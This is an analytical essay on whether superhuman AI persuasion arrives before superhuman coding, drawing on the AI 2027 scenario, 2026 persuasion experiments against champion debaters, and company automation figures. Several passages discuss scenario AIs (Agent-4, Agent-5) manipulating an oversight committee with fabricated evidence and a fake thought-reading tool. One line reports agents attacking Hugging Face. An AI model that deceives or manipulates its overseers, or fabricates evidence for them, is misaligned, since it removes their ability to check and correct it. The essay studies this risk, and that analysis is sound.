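The two orders are compatible, because the earlier one doesn't include the claim that propaganda systems outdo the best human persuaders. Those systems are tools that humans use on millions of people, and *Persuasion Tools* predicts that progress will be "gradual and slow" and that defences will improve. Agent-5, by contrast, is a single system with its own goals, playing office politics against people it has studied. Kokotajlo could therefore consistently expect mass propaganda years before ASI and a superhuman politician only weeks before it.

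He doesn't seem to have explained the change of emphasis. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, he said he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda and wasn't sure why. When Collier asked him in 2026 why so little of it had appeared, he said he usually blamed governments, companies and campaigns for adopting the technology slowly, but now doubted this explanation. He suggested that it had become uncool for technology companies to steer political debate. He also thought the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

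Apart from the measurement problem, these reasons explain why people didn't use persuasive AI and leave open whether the skill itself was late. Editing may also explain some of the difference. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 had several authors, limited space and more scrutiny than his earlier story, and that the team cut lots of subplots. He didn't say whether any involved persuasion. We can't treat the November date as a considered rejection of his earlier view.

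### The objection from self-interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible in many tasks, including this one. Computers far surpassed humans at chess because human players were a long way from the limit in that game.

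They also criticise how researchers test persuasion. Participants lose nothing by telling an experimenter that they now agree with a claim, and people often give small sums to charity without being persuaded. Getting people to do either doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into harming themselves.

Barnes had raised a similar worry based on evolution. Our ancestors had a lot to gain from manipulating others and a lot to lose from being easy to manipulate, so there shouldn't be many simple tricks left to find. The historical record also suggests that persuasion is hard. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, although Barnes suspected it was not especially well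 run.

These points count more against some kinds of superhuman persuasion than others. A voter who changes her mind about a tax isn't necessarily acting against her interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't rule out superhuman AI persuasion there. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments on this kind of persuasion in which AI out-persuaded expert humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against an AI that has to talk an official into giving up power.

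*AI 2027* avoids the objection, and a forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, explains how. The essay argues that comparing a powerful AI to a salesman is misleading, because trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest. The question is whether they notice when it tells them something wrong and care enough to investigate. The officials who rely on Agent-5 in December 2027 are in this position.

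This is a good reply, but it makes early arrival less likely, because an AI must be good enough at things other than persuasion to earn the trust it would exploit. In the story, Agent-3 wins trust mainly where people can see that its advice works. An official would have no reason to depend on an AI that was brilliant at conversation but mediocre at everything else, even if it could win an argument about taxes.

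Another reply relies on scale. Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, imagines an AI nudging people all over the internet, fitting each nudge to the recipient's emotional triggers. He argues that social media already shapes many people's opinions, so a more personal and deliberate version could be very potent. But he is describing a campaign run by a superintelligence, so his example doesn't support the case that superhuman persuasion comes first. The persuasive skills least vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seem to be those that would arrive late.

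### Where Altman and AI 2027 conflict

Whether Altman's prediction conflicts with *AI 2027* depends on how one fills in the terms he left undefined.

| Superhuman persuasion means | Superhuman general intelligence means | Conflict with AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning single conversations | ASI | None, because the story gives no date for this skill |
| Outmanoeuvring people in institutions | ASI | Same order, but a gap of only one month |
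| Outmanoeuvring people in institutions | Beating the best humans in most domains | Possibly a different order |
| Convincing anyone of anything | Either | AI 2027 makes no claim that this is possible |

Only the third reading could reverse the order. In the story, AIs surpass the best humans in most domains by October 2027, a month before Agent-5 shows its skill at office politics. Even then, the order may not be reversed, because Agent-4 may already have had that skill.

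On the second reading, Altman and AI 2027 disagree about the length of the gap. OpenBrain does decades of ordinary research in a month, but Altman was thinking about what might happen to the world in the interval, and a month leaves little time for strange outcomes. If AI progress were slower than in the story, the same order of milestones could produce a gap long enough to count as "well before". Altman and AI 2027 could then agree about persuasion and disagree only about how quickly AI research speeds up.

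I think the first reading is the most defensible version of Altman's claim, because the arguments about feedback and short planning apply to conversations but hardly to institutions.

### A superhuman persuader before March 2027

How much of AI 2027's story would have to change if Agent-2 was already more persuasive in conversation than professional campaigners when it appeared in January 2027, but was otherwise the same?

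OpenBrain's poor public approval might not change much. The company keeps Agent-2 to itself, so the public wouldn't encounter superhuman persuasion until a released model had it, most likely Agent-3-mini in July. OpenBrain's net approval is then −35%, with 60% of Americans disapproving. Moving 1% of Americans from disapproval to approval raises net approval by two points, so OpenBrain would need to convert 17.5% of Americans, or 29% of those who disapprove, to reach zero. If only half of those who disapprove discussed the company with its chatbot, the chatbot would have to convert 58% of them.

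An AI could be better than any human persuader and still fail to do this. Its listeners would have good reason to distrust what an OpenBrain product says about OpenBrain, and many would never bring the company up. Halving the deficit is a more realistic aim, since the chatbot would need to convert 29% of the people it reaches.

OpenBrain would also have to be willing to try. The slowdown ending suggests it might be, since there it secretly instructs a public model to improve people's opinion of AI, but getting caught would make matters worse. Kokotajlo told Collier that clumsy attempts to give a chatbot political views backfire horribly, and that a company serious about persuasion would use a very slight tilt. That would take time, and OpenBrain has only three months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the leak in October.

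China could use Agent-2's persuasive ability sooner, because it steals the model in February 2027. In the story, Chinese propaganda bots are already trying to turn Americans against AI. With Agent-2's help, they would have five months to work before OpenBrain's own persuader reached the public. OpenBrain's approval could easily end up lower than it is in AI 2027, so its unpopularity there is not evidence that the story rules out early persuasion.

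The October vote is more sensitive to persuasion because so few people decide it. If two members had switched sides, the 6–4 result would have been reversed in either ending. Agent-4 couldn't safely lobby the members itself, but a persuasive AI could do what *Persuasion Tools* calls coaching: draft an executive's speech, predict each member's doubts and suggest whom to approach first.

The worried researchers could also use an AI coach. They would be very unlikely to ask Agent-4 to help get itself shut down, so they would have to rely on Agent-3 or an older system, if OpenBrain's leaders let them. The executives who want to continue would be willing to use the best model available. Better coaching would only make their win more decisive in the race ending, but it could make the researchers lose in the slowdown ending, where they otherwise win.

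*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, identifies the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, since they expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they have built. Persuading them seems less important for this vote, because OpenBrain's leaders have already convinced themselves to trust Agent-4. A persuader would do better to focus on the government's representatives.

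Early persuasion could also make the committee harder to persuade. Officials learn about Agent-2's hacking in February 2027, and they would presumably learn about its skill at persuasion at the same time. In August they would no longer be asking whether AI could run better propaganda than an intelligence agency. By October they might have spent eight months reading about manipulative chatbots, and some would want to know who had written the speech they were hearing. AI coaching would help OpenBrain's executives if nobody noticed it, but a scandal about it might unite the committee against them.

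It is harder to imagine institutional skill arriving by January 2027. Agent-5's success with the committee depends partly on its fake thought-reading tool, and Agent-2 isn't good enough at AI research to build one. Agent-2 might know whom to flatter and when to keep quiet, but its technical evidence would have to survive inspection by people who understood the subject better than it did. It would need much of Agent-5's research ability to match all of Agent-5's political success, and its persuasive skill would then no longer be arriving ahead of its general ability.

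If superhuman persuasion arrived earlier, the largest change would be in who controls it. In the race ending of AI 2027, the first AI that is clearly a superhuman persuader is already working against its makers. Agent-2 has no plan to take power, so if it had this skill, it would use it for whoever was running it: OpenBrain's executives at first, then the Chinese government, and perhaps American agencies that asked for access. The immediate danger would be humans using AI to manipulate other humans, which Kokotajlo and Barnes wrote about in 2020 and 2021.

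None of them would keep the advantage for long. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, so they would have persuaders as good as Agent-2 between April and October 2027. A campaign or a smaller company might reach the same level by training a model specifically to persuade. When Agent-5 arrived in November, it would face officials who had their own AI advisers and some experience of being manipulated. They would be harder to charm than the committee in AI 2027, but they would still have no way to check the fake tool.

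## How AI persuaders compare with people, and where coding and research stand

By autumn 2026, AIs had beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at persuading people in text conversations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have an AI that could take over all of its coding. Superhuman persuasion, at least in short conversations, seems to have come before the superhuman coder.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

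The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by a team led by Kobi Hackenburg, who also ran the 2025 study of what makes models persuasive. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it conducted four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The team registered its plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

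In the first three experiments, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

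The researchers worked hard to find good human persuaders. They began with 132 ordinary online workers. They then ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. They also recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

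| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point was small enough to be chance. (AI's lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone. On the same basis, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

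No individual did better than the AIs either. The best human, one of the coached debaters, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AIs in the first two experiments. This estimate pulls each person's score towards their group's average, because a few lucky conversations can inflate a person's score. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were higher than the AIs' by a nominally significant margin, but chance could have produced about 16.

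AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the listeners who disagreed with a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AIs seem to have won mainly by writing more. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AIs to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

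*AI 2027* counts speed in the superhuman coder's favour and requires it only to match the best human in quality. By that standard, an AI that ties with champion debaters at their pace and beats them at its own would count as superhuman, even if the debaters lost only because they typed more slowly.

The experiments therefore meet the weakest definition of superhuman persuasion, which covers only a single conversation. The main doubt is whether the people tested were the best human persuaders. The researchers note that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better.

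Listeners were also poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. How strongly they suspected their partner of lying or making things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims they had heard. Agent-5 exploits a similar weakness when it gives the Oversight Committee fake evidence, although the committee has far more reason to check than a survey participant does.

### Real money, and the earlier experiments

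People can easily tell a researcher they have changed their minds, so in the fourth experiment the team measured donations. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve.

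Listeners gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, so Claude's effect was more than three times as large. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that participants lose nothing by agreeing with an experimenter, because the listeners had just received the money and could lose at most £1. AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its years with the charity, or about £36.50 each. Nobody knows whether Claude would still have the advantage if it asked strangers for that much.

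Earlier comparisons were less favourable to AI. According to the 2026 paper, an automated debating system described in 2021 couldn't match professional debaters, and early AI systems were on average about as persuasive as human communicators. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) then reported that AI was more persuasive than online workers who earned a bonus for success. Hackenburg's team copied those workers' pay for its own group of ordinary workers, who were the weakest persuaders in the table. Beating such workers is a much smaller achievement than beating champion debaters.

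The two teams also disagree about the reason for the AI's advantage. Liu and colleagues traced part of it to emphatic words, such as "completely" and "absolutely", but in the 2026 experiments the AIs used fewer of these words than the humans and still won.

The strongest evidence against a general AI advantage is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders, with an average AI lead of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But about three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences, not chance, so the average combines situations where AI does well with others where it does badly. The analysis also appeared six months before the experiments with champion debaters. Its results are a good reason not to assume that any AI will out-persuade any human, but they don't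 contradict a large experiment with newer models and long conversations.

### Would it work outside a paid text chat?

Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments rated their opinions once more, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from nothing. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. When listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. (The team hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.)

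Having the better persuader would therefore help a campaign very little if it talked to a voter ten months before an election, but might help a lot if it talked to her the night before. Barnes's answer to fading was to keep people coming back, and the researchers leave the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect to future work.

Speaking aloud might help humans. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. They could say much more at an ordinary speaking pace of around 150 words a minute, and an AI couldn't talk much faster than that without becoming hard to follow. Typing may have hurt canvassers most, since they usually work in person. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, which probably increased the AIs' lead.

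Meeting in person could also help humans persuade, because they can build rapport and draw on their standing. The researchers cite two studies that suggest the benefit may be small. In one, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. In the other, skilled, non-judgemental listening over video did not increase persuasion. But neither study compared humans with AI, and the 2026 experiments included no spoken conversations.

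These experiments did not test whether AI can get people to listen, since the participants came from an online panel that paid them about £12 an hour. Reach may also matter more than skill, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, as Hackenburg's team notes.

People wouldn't necessarily stop listening if they knew they were talking to an AI. The team cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The useful next step would be a field trial that compares AI with human canvassers among people who never volunteered for a study.

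### Lobbying, coalitions and months of politics

None of these experiments tests the kind of persuasion that Agent-5 uses on the Oversight Committee. Every conversation was between one persuader and one listener who were strangers, and nobody presented the other side. A lobbyist, by contrast, has rivals who talk to the same official the next day. If both sides use equally good AIs, superhuman skill might not win either of them many votes.

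The AIs in the experiments also had only arguments to offer. Someone building a coalition has to find a deal that people with different interests will accept, then convince each of them that the others will keep their word. She may give up something she wants this month to win a favour next year. A 14-minute conversation about a policy doesn't require any of this.

Even the ability to change opinions may be less useful than it seems. According to the 2026 paper, earlier research found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. A committee vote is an action, and it may affect the voter's career. An AI that persuades mainly by supplying many facts might convince a member that a plan is sensible without getting her to vote for it.

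Researchers could test some of this without involving a government. For instance, they could ask groups of volunteers to divide a real budget over several weeks, and assign human or AI lobbyists to the competing causes. The lobbyists would have to learn who influences whom, make promises and deal with the consequences. If the AI lobbyists succeeded, that would fall well short of showing that an AI could manipulate a cabinet, but it would be much better evidence than an opinion poll taken after a chat.

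### Coding and research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The experiments on persuasion are unusually careful. The evidence on coding and research is harder to judge because most of it comes from companies describing their own work.

Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

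Anthropic reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give evaluators from other organisations access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may soon be able to check such claims.

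A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, if the figures are right. Claude is still well below a superhuman coder, since it needs close direction for most of the work the index covers. The company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, a large number even compared with OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3, though Claude is a weaker coder than Agent-3.

Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and an AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole project goes less than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. An AI could therefore write nearly all of a company's code but speed up its research only modestly.

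OpenAI's figures are similar. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own measurements, its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one in May.

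The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents run rather than how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise explains that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

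### How much faster does AI make the work?

The most useful measure would be how much faster researchers work with AI than without it, but estimates differ widely. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, staff put the speedup at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI help is equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Its author thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

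Little controlled evidence exists to decide between them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial and found that early-2025 AI tools made programmers slower. A later METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

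Test scores don't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure. It also reports that AIs went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench test to nearly all of them in fifteen months. But it concedes that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that such tests may not reflect automation in practice, and proposes that companies track measures such as capital's share of research spending.

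For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these disclosures as "patchy" and voluntary. A company could in principle have a superhuman coder without disclosing it. That seems unlikely at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both have published detailed accounts of how much they still rely on people.

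### The AI 2027 authors' revised dates

The AI Futures Project also treats full coding automation as still to come. Early in the year, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, were behind. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

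The speedup from AI was behind too, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story. In AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That is a stricter measure than Redwood's 1.55, which counts only labour.

By summer, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from the team's removal of some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had fallen short. The grading doesn't help predict when superhuman persuasion will arrive, which AI 2027 doesn't describe until 2027.

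The team calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. The superhuman coder is a somewhat harder milestone. AI 2027 places it about 23 months after publication, so at 75% of the pace it would arrive after about 31 months, in autumn 2027.

The team's overall forecasts are later than that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AIs were completing longer coding tasks sooner than either had expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. In summer, the team reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

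Its preferred method now starts from the coding speedup. The gain from using AI, which is the speedup minus 1, doubles at a steady rate until the speedup reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

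The same calculation shows how much the disagreement about today's speedup matters.

| Coding speedup today | Whose figure | Months until a speedup of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's later study | 44 |
| 1.75 | Redwood Research, for research engineering | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | 13 |

The starting point shifts the date by less than a year, except at the very bottom of the range. The doubling time matters just as much, and Kokotajlo bases his estimate of it partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. If the staff increasingly overestimate the speedup, the real doubling time is longer and all these dates are too early.

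The AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that three methods, based on coding speedup, company revenue and the length of tasks AIs can complete, give similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the team's earlier model on similar grounds. Changing one uncertain input in that model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and predicts that AI will take over nearly all AI research around 2032.

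The AI Futures Project now assumes in all its forecasts that companies go as fast as the technology allows, but they don't always do so. For example, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in summer 2026 after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. More pauses would delay the coding and research milestones, but they wouldn't undo the persuasive skill that models already have.

### Which came first?

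| Skill | Human benchmark | Best evidence | Date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions in a text conversation | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | AI leads by 4 to 6 points in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | October 2025 to May 2026 | Speech, unpaid listeners, lasting effects |
| Raising money in a text conversation | Professional canvassers | AI raises over three times as much, in the same paper | Spring 2026 | Sums above £1, repeat donations |
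| Politics inside institutions | Experienced lobbyists and politicians | None | None | Any direct test |
| All the coding in AI research | A company's best coder | Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, by the company's own count | Mid-2026 | Code that needs no human review, outside checks |
| All cognitive work in AI research | A company's best researcher | Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, and OpenAI reports a "research intern" (both self-reported) | August and September 2026 | Setting priorities, working without human help |

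For short text conversations, the evidence supports Altman's order. The conversations in the first two experiments took place around November 2025. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, persuasion would have come 16 months earlier. If Kokotajlo's spring forecast for the automated coder is right, the lead will be at least two and a half years, and if Lifland's is right, it will be four and a half.

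The comparison is somewhat unfair to coding, though, because a conversation with a stranger is a small part of persuasion, whereas a superhuman coder has to do every kind of coding that AI research requires. AIs can already complete programming tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, but nobody has shown an AI persuader that can carry out a plan lasting even a few days. If the persuasion milestone were as broad as the coding one, AI wouldn't have reached either, and it would be hard to tell which was closer.

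The persuasion evidence is more reliable, which partly makes up for this. Hackenburg's team randomly assigned listeners and paid experts to do their best, while the coding figures come mostly from companies that benefit from seeming advanced. If those figures exaggerate coding ability, correcting them would strengthen the case that persuasion in short conversations came first.

The case doesn't apply to institutional politics. AI's advantage in the experiments depended on sending more information than a human could type, and busy officials won't read it all. Officials also know many of the people trying to persuade them, and the researchers caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already trusts.

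The companies' reports offer a weak hint that political skill will come later. OpenAI's agents write a lot of code but do very little high-level planning, and people still decide which projects deserve resources. Deciding what to pursue takes research taste, where feedback is as slow as it is in politics. The hint is weak because companies may keep these decisions for themselves even if AI could make them well. Also, according to one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, preliminary tests suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at judging research ideas, at least on tasks where someone can check the answer.
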